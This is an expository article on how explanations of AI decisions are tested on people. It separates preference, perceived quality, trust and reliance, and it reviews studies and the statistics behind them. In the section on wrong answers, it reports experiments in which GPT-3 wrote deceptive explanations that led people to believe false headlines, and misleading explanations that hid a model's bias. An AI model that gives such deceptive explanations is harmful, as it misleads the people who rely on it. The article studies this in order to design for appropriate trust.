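# Testing AI explanations on people: preference, perceived quality and appropriate trust

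## What an explanation is for, and what a study of it can measure

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to give people reasons for what an AI system decided or did. Researchers test these explanations by asking people whether they like an explanation, think it is good, and trust the system. They also observe behaviour, especially whether people follow the system when it is right and stop when it is wrong. Opinions and behaviour can disagree, so a study that measures only one can't establish the other.

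A robot that makes pancakes shows what such a test looks like. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gave people short accounts of a situation and of what a machine did in it. In one of them the robot has put its ingredients into a bowl and has no mixer, so it mixes by hand. Some participants then read an explanation with three parts: the robot has the goal of making pancake mix, it has the goal of making pancakes, and it lacks a mixer. Others read only "I did this because I do not have a mixer." A third group got no explanation at all. (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention, the notions that designers use to build this kind of software agent. Where the robot's text reads "I want", it refers to a goal in the program.)

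A *scenario* is a described situation together with the action the system took in it. The three-part answer is a *full explanation*, which answers "why did you do X?" and lists every reason its method identifies as relevant. The short answer is a *contrastive explanation*, which answers "why did you do X instead of F?" and gives only the reasons that separate X from F.

### Fact and foil

The action taken, X, is the *fact*, and the alternative, F, is the *foil*. In the pancake scenario, the fact is mixing by hand. The foil is presumably mixing with a machine, but the robot doesn't mention it in its short answer, so the reader has to infer it.

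The short answer leaves out both goals because they would have been equally good reasons for using a mixer. The philosopher David Lewis turned this idea into a test, which Lipton describes and criticises in *Making a Difference*. Lewis held that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. In his own example, he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. He also wanted to be near good friends, but he had good friends in Oxford too, so that wish explains the trip but not the choice of Monash over Oxford. Lipton objected that if both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still pass the test but would not explain the choice. He proposed looking for an actual difference between the two cases instead. Lewis's version is good enough for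 the robot, since the missing mixer passes the test and the goals fail it.

Lipton (1990), in *Contrastive Explanation*, defended the view that to explain an event is to give its cause. But an event has many causes, and one that satisfies one person may not satisfy another. People ask why an event happened rather than some alternative (the foil) because the foil determines which cause answers the question. Lipton's later paper gives the example of a famine in India. The drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in other years, and the government's failure to store food explains why it struck India rather than other countries.

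Lipton also thought that a bare "why?" is often too vague to answer, because it amounts to asking what would have been different beforehand if the event had not happened, and there are usually too many possibilities to list. Naming a foil narrows them and can make the answer more useful. If a car belches black smoke, a complete list of the causes will include many that also make the engine run, and an owner who removes one of those may end up with a car that does not move. Asking why the car smokes *rather than running normally* leads towards the fault. *Explainable AI* (Miller and colleagues, 2017) also takes from Lipton the point that such a question may be easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only what differs between the two cases, not every cause of the event.

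*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) brought this literature to AI researchers by surveying more than 250 social science publications. Most later work on contrastive explanation builds on two of its conclusions. The first is that people ask why one event happened instead of another, even when they don't mention the other event. The second is that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and instead pick one or two. Miller complained that builders of explainable AI relied mostly on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

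This is evidence about how people explain things to each other. Applying it to machines requires a further assumption, which Miller takes from the researchers de Graaf and Malle, that people give artificial agents human-like traits and so will expect human-like explanations from them. That seems plausible, but it only predicts what people will ask for, and a person can get the answer they asked for and still be no better at judging the system.

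A contrastive explanation can also fail by addressing the wrong contrast, a problem that a full explanation mostly avoids. In an example from Miller and colleagues, Mr Jones opens a window "because he was hot". That doesn't help someone who wondered why he didn't turn on the air conditioner, since being hot is a reason to do either. Likewise, "I do not have a mixer" doesn't help a person who wondered why the robot didn't borrow one.

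Contrastive and counterfactual explanations are closely related, and writers often treat them as the same. According to *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024), a contrastive explanation gives the reason the fact occurred and the foil did not, while a counterfactual one identifies which past events would have brought the foil about. For example, "If I had had a mixer, I would have used it" is counterfactual, though it differs little from a contrastive explanation because there are only two ways to mix. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) likewise notes that the distinction blurs in systems that sort cases into two classes, but it is real when there are more.

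### Five things a study can measure

A researcher who has both explanations of the hand-mixing and wants to know which is better could mean at least five things by "better". The table's questions on preference, quality, understanding and trust follow Winikoff's survey. That survey has no reliance task, so the one in the last row is an invented example.

| Outcome | What it is | Example question or task |
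|---|---|---|
| Preference | Which of two or more explanations a person chooses when comparing them | Read both explanations of the hand-mixing. Which do you prefer, and how strongly? |
| Perceived quality | How good a person rates one explanation | How far do you agree that this explanation "is satisfying"? That it "seems complete"? |
| Perceived understanding | How well people say they understand the system | How far do you agree with "I understand how the autonomous system made this decision"? |
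| Trust | An attitude: the belief that the system will do what it should | How far do you agree with "I trust the autonomous system"? |
| Reliance | A behaviour: following the system's advice or leaving a task to it | The robot proposes its next step. Let it go ahead, or choose a different step yourself. |

Preference differs from perceived quality because it requires a comparison. A person can rate the quality of one explanation without ever having seen another. Someone who reads only the three-part answer may find it satisfying, then see the short one and think the other parts were unnecessary.

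Perceived understanding is self-reported. To find out whether people actually understand the robot, a researcher has to test them, for instance by asking what it will do tomorrow when there is a mixer in the kitchen. Some people who say they understand the robot will answer incorrectly.

None of the five is the right measure for every purpose. An explanation may be meant to help an engineer find a bug or an investigator decide who is to blame for an accident. *Effectiveness* is how well an explanation achieves its purpose, which here is appropriate trust or reliance. Winikoff rightly separates preference from effectiveness, because people may prefer explanations that work less well. But he uses "effectiveness" to refer to people's own reports of how much they trusted the system, how well they understood it, and whether they believed it had done the right thing. His results on effectiveness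 therefore don't show that people made better decisions.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Miller writes that much explainable AI work assumes that making systems more transparent will help people understand them better, and that people will therefore trust them. This assumption makes it easy to count any rise in trust as a success. The best-known argument against doing so predates the current wave of AI and comes from research on autopilots and factory controls.

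Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Their review opens with cases of too much trust. Pilots trusted an autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in paper mills had too little trust, and lost the benefit of automatic controllers by rejecting them. Raising everyone's trust would have helped in the paper mills but made things worse on the ship.

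Lee and See's advice is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". *Appropriate trust* matches how trustworthy the system is, so it is high where the system is right and low where it is wrong. They describe this match in three ways. *Calibration* is whether the level of trust corresponds to what the system can do. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. *Resolution* is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. A person who trusts an excellent controller and a mediocre one about equally has poor resolution, even if their average trust is about right. *Specificity* is whether trust is tied to a particular function and moment. Somebody might sensibly trust the robot to mix batter but not to flip a pancake, or trust a navigation system except when it has lost its signal.

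A researcher can't learn any of this from a single trust score without also knowing how good the system is. The score can also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Lee and See report that a research article seemed more trustworthy with a formal photograph of its author and less trustworthy with an informal one. Other studies in their review found that cool colours and a balanced layout raise trust in a web page. An explanation could similarly raise trust by looking thorough.

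Trust also does not lead directly to reliance. In the model that Lee and See adopt, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only when circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. People who are sure of their own skill tend to keep manual control when their trust in the machine is low. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) see the same gap in recent experiments on AI advice. One person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, while another may distrust it but have to use it anyway. Their trust scores don't show whether either person can tell good advice from bad.

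### Right and wrong, followed and not followed

To find that out, a researcher has to record, for each case, whether the system was right and whether the person followed it.

| | The system is right | The system is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The person follows it** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **The person does not follow it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

*Appropriate reliance* means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, so it covers two cells of the table. *Over-reliance* is following incorrect advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for roughly the same two failures. They also acknowledge that treating reliance as yes-or-no, as the table does, is a simplification, since people can hand over part of a task or monitor the machine with only part of their attention.

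Counting how often a person follows a system is not enough to show whether they rely on it appropriately. Suppose a system is right in eight cases out of ten. Anna follows it in those eight and overrules it in the other two. Ben also follows it eight times, but in six of the good cases and both of the bad ones. They rely on the system at the same rate, but Anna makes no mistakes and Ben makes four, two by following bad advice and two by rejecting good advice. Someone who follows all ten recommendations makes only two mistakes, fewer than Ben, without ever telling good advice from bad. Raees and Papangelis argue that following everything a highly accurate system recommends can produce good results but is still not appropriate reliance.

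A study therefore also needs cases in which the system is wrong. Mixing by hand is sensible for a robot without a mixer, so that scenario can fill only the left-hand column. If an explanation makes people more willing to accept the hand-mixing, that may be a gain, or they may have become more willing to accept whatever the robot does, and the scenario cannot separate the two.

### Why each person gets only one kind of explanation

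A computer randomly allocated Winikoff's participants to the full, the contrastive or the no-explanation group. An experiment in which each participant is randomly given only one condition has a *between-subjects design*. The reason for this design is close to Lipton's account of contrast. To learn what an explanation does to Anna's trust, a researcher would ideally compare Anna after reading it with Anna at the same moment without having read it. Since that is impossible, the researcher compares groups of people who are alike in other respects. If people picked their own group, those who asked for an explanation might be the more suspicious ones, and the explanation would then appear to have caused their low trust. Random allocation makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. If one group then trusts the robot more, by a margin that chance alone would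 rarely produce, the researcher can conclude that the difference in what the groups read caused it. This conclusion applies to group averages and does not show how Anna herself would have answered in another group.

The group without an explanation shows whether explanations improve reliance at all. With only the other two groups, a researcher might find that contrastive explanations produce better reliance than full ones and recommend them, without learning that people did better still with no explanation. Only the two groups that see an explanation can rate its quality. Preference can't be measured by showing each group a different version, because a person has to read both explanations to choose between them. Winikoff left that comparison until after the questions on trust, when seeing the other version could no longer affect the answers.

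## Why people can prefer an explanation that does not help them

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, a study using photographs of food, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) found that most participants preferred the kind of explanation that made people worse at catching the system's errors. Researchers therefore can't assume that the explanation people prefer is the one that helps them rely on a system appropriately. Asking about preference takes a minute, but testing reliance requires people to make a series of decisions, some of them with wrong advice.

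### Ingredient lists against photographs

The participants looked at 24 photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. Some also saw recommendations from a simulated AI system. The researchers had prepared these recommendations and made 75% of them right. The final analysis covered 102 people, of whom 18 worked without AI, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations.

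Those 65 people saw one kind of explanation for twelve of the meals and another kind for the other twelve. The *rule-like* kind listed the main ingredients that the system had recognised on the plate. The researchers call it deductive because the reader applies a general rule (nuts and cream cheese are fatty) to the meal in the picture. The *example-based* kind, which they call inductive, showed photographs of four other meals that the system had classed as similar, and readers had to draw their own conclusion. Neither kind is contrastive, so we can't use the experiment to choose between Winikoff's two explanations, but we can use it to judge how far to trust a preference.

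| | Rule-like | Example-based |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who preferred it | 63% | 37% |
| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Correct decisions when the system was right | 81% | 78% |
| Correct decisions when the system was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so anyone who answered incorrectly after a wrong recommendation had followed it. Over-reliance, as defined in the previous section, was 52% with the rule-like explanations and 37% with the example-based ones.

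The system mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and this error suggests why the photographs helped. People can spot the mistake fairly easily when they see four pictures of fries next to a picture of churros, but with an ingredient list they have to compare words with a picture. If this is the reason, the result may have more to do with the difference between pictures and words than with the difference between examples and rules.

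The effect is also smaller than the percentages suggest. Each person saw about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, so a gap of 15 points is less than half a meal per person on average. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in a group of this size (p = .01), and the researchers got the same main results when they repeated the study. The evidence for the preference is weaker. About 41 of 65 people preferred ingredient lists, which is right at the conventional limit of statistical significance (p = .05). The comparison is also between the majority's preference and everyone's average performance, so the people who preferred ingredient lists may not be the ones who accepted bad advice.

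### How often the system would have to be right

The rule-like explanations did slightly better when the system was right and much worse when it was wrong. Which kind gives better results overall therefore depends on how often the system is right. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are correct, overall accuracy is:

- with rule-like explanations, 0.81*p* + 0.48(1 − *p*)
- with example-based explanations, 0.78*p* + 0.63(1 − *p*)

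The first is larger when 0.03*p* is greater than 0.15(1 − *p*), which means when *p* is above 0.15/0.18, or about 83%.

| System is right | Overall accuracy, rule-like | Overall accuracy, example-based |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 64.5% | 70.5% |
| 75% | 72.8% | 74.3% |
| 83.3% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| 95% | 79.4% | 77.3% |

At 75%, the rate in the experiment, the two totals are only 1.5 points apart, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference in overall accuracy. The difference appears only in a separate analysis of the cases the system got wrong, so researchers who looked only at the totals would have concluded that the choice of explanation didn't matter.

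The 83% threshold is only an illustration, because the difference between 81% and 78% was not statistically significant. If the true advantage of the rule-like explanations were one point instead of three, the threshold would be 94%, and if it were six points, 71%. If there were no advantage, the example-based explanations would be better for any system that ever made a mistake. The calculation also assumes that people would check a more accurate system just as carefully, which seems doubtful. It also assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. If accepting bad advice were ten times as bad as rejecting good advice, the preferred explanation would be better only above 98% accuracy.

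### The preference reversed when people had to pay attention

A separate group of 183 people saw the same meals but had a different task. They learned the true fat content, read an explanation, and predicted what the system would decide. Evaluations of explainable AI often use prediction tasks like this in place of real decisions, because people who can predict a system presumably understand it.

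The researchers asked this group which system they would prefer if they had to evaluate the fat content of meals, and 62% chose the example-based one. People who actually did this task had chosen the rule-like one. The trust ratings also reversed, with this group giving the example-based system 3.55 and the rule-like one 3.40. People predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation, getting 64% right, so their predictions did not show that one kind would be better for catching errors.

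Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to mental effort, which people avoid when they can. The prediction task required people to study the explanations, so they preferred the kind that was easier to study. They rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, and 61% said the lists took more thought. In the decision task, people could ignore the explanation and accept the recommendation, and the researchers suspect many did so when they saw an ingredient list. People may also have thought a system with harder explanations was more competent.

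This account fits both results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them, and they report ratings of mental demand only for the prediction task. They also had eleven people, mostly graduate students, do the real decision task in a laboratory while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example-based explanations and nine said they trusted them more, which matches the prediction task better than the decision task. The researchers think that talking about the explanations made people attend to them. That's plausible, but if all eleven had chosen at random between the two kinds of explanation, eight or more would have picked the examples about one time in nine. Graduate students in a laboratory also differ from online workers in other ways.

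The participants' comments are more useful than the number of people who made each one. With photographs, one participant often judged the meal first and then looked at the recommendation for confirmation. With ingredient lists, people tended to go through the explanation and recommendation before deciding. Someone who already has an answer can more easily notice that the system's answer is different. But although many participants said that errors were easier to spot with the photographs, they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had them. Some hadn't noticed that the main picture showed a different food, and others thought it was similar enough.

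Stronger evidence for the effort account comes from experiments that test whether people decide better when they are made to think. In one, described by Buçinca and colleagues, Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting an algorithm's advice and found that people made the best decisions when they had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes another, in which researchers limited people's access to food recommendations so that they had to reason for themselves. Over-reliance fell, but people found the restricted versions more demanding, which could put them off using such a system.

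Winikoff's preference question is more like the prediction task than the decision task, because his participants saw the explanations but had no decisions to make. People who are busy working with the robot may therefore not share their preference.

### Short plans and long answers

People can also judge an explanation by features they can see before using it, such as its length or how familiar it seems. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* with plans, or step-by-step instructions for solving a problem. Plans aren't explanations of what an AI did, but in both cases a person has to judge from reading a text whether it will help.

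Language models wrote two plans for answering each of 300 maths and trivia questions, without giving away the answers. The 126 participants read both plans for each question they saw, picked the one that looked more helpful, and then answered with one of the two, assigned at random. The researchers recorded whether the first answer was correct and how long it took. They combined these measures using item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a question's difficulty from the skill of the person answering it. They counted the plan that made the question easier as the helpful one.

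The preferred plan was also the helpful one in 52% of the maths pairs and 55.7% of the trivia pairs, where guessing would give 50%. I would not put much weight on these two numbers alone, -- 

since only about seven people used each plan. With so few, the researchers will sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as helpful, which pulls the agreement towards 50% even if people choose fairly well. A second comparison avoids this problem. Because chance decided which plan people got, Balepur and colleagues could compare people who got the plan they wanted with people who got the other one. There was rarely any difference in accuracy or speed, so people were not choosing the plans that suited them personally either.

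People's choices followed visible features of the plans. In both trivia and maths, they preferred plans with fewer steps and fewer words per step. They also liked trivia plans that repeated words from the question and maths plans with repetitive wording, which may look more structured. A standard readability score did not predict preference in either subject, so "easy to read" here refers more to being short and orderly than to using simple words. None of these features predicted which maths plans helped.

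The researchers also read all 129 cases in which most people preferred the less helpful plan. In one, people had to work out how many three-pointers a basketball player averaged per game, given that she scored 345 points in 15 games, including four free throws and five two-pointers per game. One plan works with totals for all the games and divides by 15 at the end. The other starts by finding her points per game. Most people preferred the first, perhaps because the method is more familiar, but only 30% of those who used it got the right answer, compared with 100% of those who used the second. In another case, the preferred plan was to find everything in a single web search. This looked efficient, but the search led to an irrelevant page, which nobody could have predicted from reading the plan.

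Length can have the opposite effect when people are judging an answer instead of carrying out instructions. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three language models, all now old, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In the experiments on length, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, the short ones had 24 to 34, and the shortest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

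People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was a hundred words longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this ability with *AUC*, the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. People scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, and the data favoured no real difference between the two.

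People may take length as a sign of competence. But the longer texts also contained more arguments, so people may have found the content convincing and paid no attention to length. Either way, the extra material had about the same effect whether the answer was right or wrong.

The two studies are compatible because each extra step in a plan is more work for the person following it, while an extra sentence supporting an answer takes very little effort to read. This matters when comparing full and contrastive explanations, because full ones are usually longer. Readers might find full explanations tedious and prefer contrastive ones, yet be more confident in the system after reading the full ones.

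### Feeling that one understands

People also overrate how much they understand. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write a step-by-step explanation of how the device works, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell because people discovered gaps in their knowledge when they tried to explain the device. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimation the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

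An explanation of an AI decision could create a similar illusion, since a reader who understands every sentence may think they understand the system. In the food experiment, people who saw explanations reported slightly better understanding than people who saw only recommendations (3.84 against 3.67 out of 5). But reported understanding was about the same with ingredient lists as with photographs, even though the photographs helped people catch far more errors.

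Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) found a similar mismatch in *Features of Explainability*. They had 127 people predict the decisions of a simple system that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. Some people read causal explanations, such as "she is over the limit because she drank on an empty stomach", while others read counterfactual ones, such as "if she had eaten, she would have been under the limit". People found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more. Counterfactual explanations also led to better predictions than no explanation, but not than causal explanations.

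That may be because the two sentences carry almost the same information. The study shows that people can be happier with a counterfactual explanation without learning any more from it. A causal explanation of this kind names one factor, so it is much shorter than a full explanation, and the study doesn't show how a full one would compare.

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, tested understanding directly. They trained programs to drive a car on a simulated motorway by rewarding them for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. The programs had different priorities among these behaviours, and participants had to work out what each program's priorities were.

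One explanation let people see the consequences of a choice by showing what the car did alongside what would have happened if it had taken its second-best action. To produce the alternative, the researchers forced the second-best action and then let the program drive as usual for seven more steps. They picked moments at which the two paths led to very different results, measured as |V(fact) − V(foil)|, where V is the program's estimate of the future reward from the point each path has reached. The other explanation showed the reasons for a choice with a bar chart of how much of each type of reward the program expected from each action.

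In two studies, people who saw both explanations did better than people who saw only one. Part of Amitai and colleagues' argument for their method was that people prefer explanations that contrast alternatives, as Miller's survey reports. Their result suggests that a contrast can leave out something useful, even if people like that form. But people have to study the explanations to work out a program's priorities, as they did for the prediction task in the food experiment. These results don't show whether the combination would help someone decide when to let the car drive.

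### Good reasons for wrong answers

An explanation can give people a reason to accept a conclusion, even a false one. To measure how strong this effect is, Danry and colleagues had 589 participants rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). Participants then saw feedback from an AI system and could change their ratings. About half of the feedback was wrong. One group saw only a label such as "This is FALSE", while the other also saw a reason.

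The language model GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing sentences that began "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". The researchers kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each headline. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports that the two sets did not differ significantly in word count or reading level, so length can't easily explain a difference between them.

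Explanations made wrong labels more harmful. Wrong labels alone raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in the false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings *more* than honest ones did. This is the result in their title, but it is less secure. They had not planned the comparison in advance, and people's initial ratings could account for the difference. If someone already thinks a true headline is probably true, an honest explanation can raise their rating only a little, while a deceptive one can lower it much further.

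People believed false headlines less when the explanation did not logically support the label. But scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not protect them from deceptive explanations, and those who said they knew more about a topic were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. That last result fits with people overrating their own understanding.

The experiment shows persuasion rather than preference, because it did not ask people which explanations they liked. It was also a harsh test, since few people would keep using a system that was wrong half the time. Still, the same thing can happen with explanations of how a system works. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid its bias.

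### When liking and benefit agree

People's subjective ratings sometimes match how much an explanation helps them. In the food experiment, people who saw either kind of explanation trusted the system more and found it more helpful than people who saw only recommendations. They also made more correct decisions, 74% against 68%.

The likely reason is that the system was much better at the task than the participants. It got 75% right, while people without any AI got 46%. Anything that makes people follow such a system more often will tend to improve their results, even if they also follow its bad advice more often. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%, slightly better than the group that saw explanations.

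In other cases, the feature that people like is useful. Short trivia plans were both more popular and more helpful in the study by Balepur and colleagues, probably because each extra step meant another search that could go wrong. In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) found that people judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones. Counterfactual explanations made people no better at predicting the system's decisions, as in the study by Warren and colleagues, but did help them make better decisions of their own. So whether the preferred explanation is better can depend on the task.

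Feedback may also matter. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gave 286 people one of seven kinds of explanation or none while they answered multiple-choice questions with a virtual assistant's help. People who rated the assistant as more explainable also trusted it more and got more answers right. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after each question and filled in the questionnaires at the end, so they could have learned whether the assistant was helping before they rated it.

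The result could also mean that people who had done well were in a mood to give high ratings. Silva and colleagues say they did not investigate what caused the correlation. Feedback alone also can't be enough, since people who used plans found out whether their answers were right and still didn't choose the more helpful plans. They never saw how they would have done on the same question with the other plan. To learn which of two explanations works better, people may need to use both and see the results of each.

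People may judge a system more accurately and still not make better decisions. Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording of a model's answers to its confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when its confidence was low. People became better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers did not improve because they knew too little about the subjects to find the right answers themselves. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

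## Measuring preference and perceived quality

Researchers can find out which explanation people prefer by asking them to choose between two, say how strongly they prefer one, rank several, or choose which system to keep using. Each format needs its own statistical test and can show a false preference or hide a real one.

### Choosing between two explanations

In a *forced choice*, people read the full and the contrastive explanation of the hand-mixing and must pick one. Suppose 26 of 40 people pick the contrastive explanation. A *binomial test* gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if everyone had chosen by tossing a coin, which here is about 8%. Researchers usually want less than 5%, so this is weak evidence of a preference. The same 65% in a group of 80 would be much stronger evidence, because chance produces such a split only about 1% of the time.

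The count shows how many people lean each way but not how strongly. People with no preference also have to pick something, and they may take the explanation on the left. Suppose 30 people prefer the full explanation, 30 prefer the contrastive one, and 40 have no preference and pick the one on the left. If the contrastive explanation is always on the left, it wins by 70 to 30, which looks like strong evidence that people prefer it. Randomising the sides for each participant solves this, since the 40 then divide about equally.

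Winikoff's 2026 survey also asked people how strongly they preferred one explanation. A common format has five answers, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", with "no preference" in the middle. Researchers can score the answers from −2 to +2 and use a *one-sample Wilcoxon signed-rank test* to check whether the answers favor A or B. They drop the zeros, rank the other answers by strength regardless of direction, and add up the ranks for each option.

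Suppose ten people answer +2, +2, +2, +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, −1 and −2. Dropping the zeros leaves eight answers, which are ranked by size, ignoring sign. The four answers of +1 or −1 share ranks 1 to 4, so each gets the average of 2.5, and the four answers of +2 or −2 share ranks 5 to 8, so each gets 6.5. The positive ranks add up to 27 and the negative ones to 9, compared with 18 each if they were perfectly balanced. If there were no preference, a gap at least this large would occur about 27% of the time, so these ten answers are very little evidence of one.

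Dropping the zeros can make a preference look more important than it is. If 90 out of 100 people have no preference and the other 10 mildly prefer the contrastive explanation, the test still gives p = .002.

The median can also hide strong preferences. If 45 people strongly prefer the full explanation, 45 strongly prefer the contrastive one, and ten are neutral, the median answer is "no preference" and a Wilcoxon test shows no significant preference. The median would be the same if all 100 people were neutral. But a designer should probably let people in the divided group choose which explanation they get, while the neutral group could be given either. Researchers should therefore publish the number of people who gave each answer.

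### Ranking several explanations

In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) asked people to rank five explanations of why SAM, an imaginary phone assistant, bought its owner a bus ticket home. The purchase is surprising because the owner usually walks or cycles.

The explanations combined four kinds of reason. The *beliefs* were that no bicycle was available and that there was money for the fare. The *valuing* was that the bus was quicker than walking, and that SAM believed speed mattered most to the owner. The *desire* was to let the owner catch the bus, and the *link* was that catching it required a ticket.

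| Explanation | Reasons it contains | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | Beliefs, valuing | Top |
| E1 | Beliefs, valuing, desire, link | Middle |
| E3 | Valuing | Middle |
| E4 | Beliefs | Bottom |
| E5 | Beliefs, desire | Bottom |

To turn many people's choices into one ordering, researchers often use the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each option a strength *s*, and the probability that people choose A over B is:

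P(A over B) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B))

If A has strength 3 and B has strength 1, people should choose A 75% of the time. The researcher looks for the strengths that best fit all the observed choices. The same idea works for a complete ranking if we treat it as a series of choices: a person picks a favourite from all five explanations, then from the remaining four, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking an explanation is its strength divided by the total strength of those still available. Winikoff and Sidorenko used this extension, called the *rank-ordered logit*.

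They estimated that including a valuing made the odds of preferring an explanation about eleven times as high, compared with about 2.3 times for beliefs and 1.7 times for desires. Including a link cut the odds by more than two thirds. The order of these effects is more believable than their exact sizes, because E2 and E4 are the only pair that differ only in the valuing, so anything else that made E2 more appealing than E4 would count as an effect of valuings.

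SAM's owner presumably wants to know why it chose the bus instead of walking or cycling. The missing bicycle rules out cycling, but only the valuing compares the bus with walking. People may have preferred the valuing because it answered that question, rather than because they especially like hearing about an assistant's values.

The results also don't support making explanations as short as possible. E2 is longer than E3 and E4, and the longest explanation, E1, did not come last. Winikoff and Sidorenko warn that only E1 included the link, so people may have objected to E1's length rather than to the link.

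A ranking has limits too. Someone who finds all five explanations useless will still rank one first. The model also assumes that the same strengths apply to everyone, so two groups with opposite preferences can again look like indifference.

### Choosing after use

People can answer all these questions without using the system, but the reversal Buçinca and colleagues found in the food experiment suggests that using it can change what they prefer. A more realistic method is to have people work with both versions and then choose one for the remaining tasks. The researcher can use a binomial test here too, as long as the order in which people use the versions is randomised.

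Participants have more reason to take this choice seriously, because they have to use the version they choose. But they are choosing a whole system, so both versions must act identically apart from their explanations, and make the same mistakes. Otherwise participants may stop using one version because it made an annoying error, and the researcher will blame its explanations.

Even experienced users don't always choose what works best. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) describes older research on ordinary computer interfaces in which people consistently preferred one that slowed them down. In another study it cites, people preferred a slower way of entering data as long as it was no more than 20% slower than the alternative.

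### Rating a single explanation

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is the best-known questionnaire for rating the quality of a single explanation. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, drawing on research on explanation and trust. They defined satisfaction as how well users feel they understand the system.

Their later article, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), gives seven statements that people rate on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The statements are that the explanation lets them know how the system works, is satisfying, has enough detail, seems complete, tells them how to use the system, is useful to their goals and shows how accurate the system is.

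The 2018 version began with nine statements. Hoffman and colleagues gave them to 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The raters marked each statement as essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. The researchers converted the answers into a score from −1 to +1, where zero means that half the raters supported a statement. The average was 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, below the recommended minimum of 0.50. The scoring was also generous, because it counted both "essential" and "useful" as support, whereas Lawshe, the psychologist who devised the method, counted only "essential".

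This exercise shows that many researchers found the statements relevant. Hoffman and colleagues tested whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones by asking eight students and junior researchers to rate explanations of things like cruise control. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p < .08). The test was also easy, because the bad explanations were sparse, partly irrelevant and partly false. It doesn't show that the scale can distinguish an accurate full explanation from an accurate contrastive one.

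The scale also has no statement on which an explanation can lose points for including too much, which matters when comparing full and contrastive explanations. The original version had one such statement, that the explanation contains irrelevant details. Many raters found it confusing, probably because agreeing with it would mean dissatisfaction, so the researchers dropped it. A full explanation can gain points for detail and completeness, but a contrastive one gets no direct credit for leaving out what the reader doesn't need.

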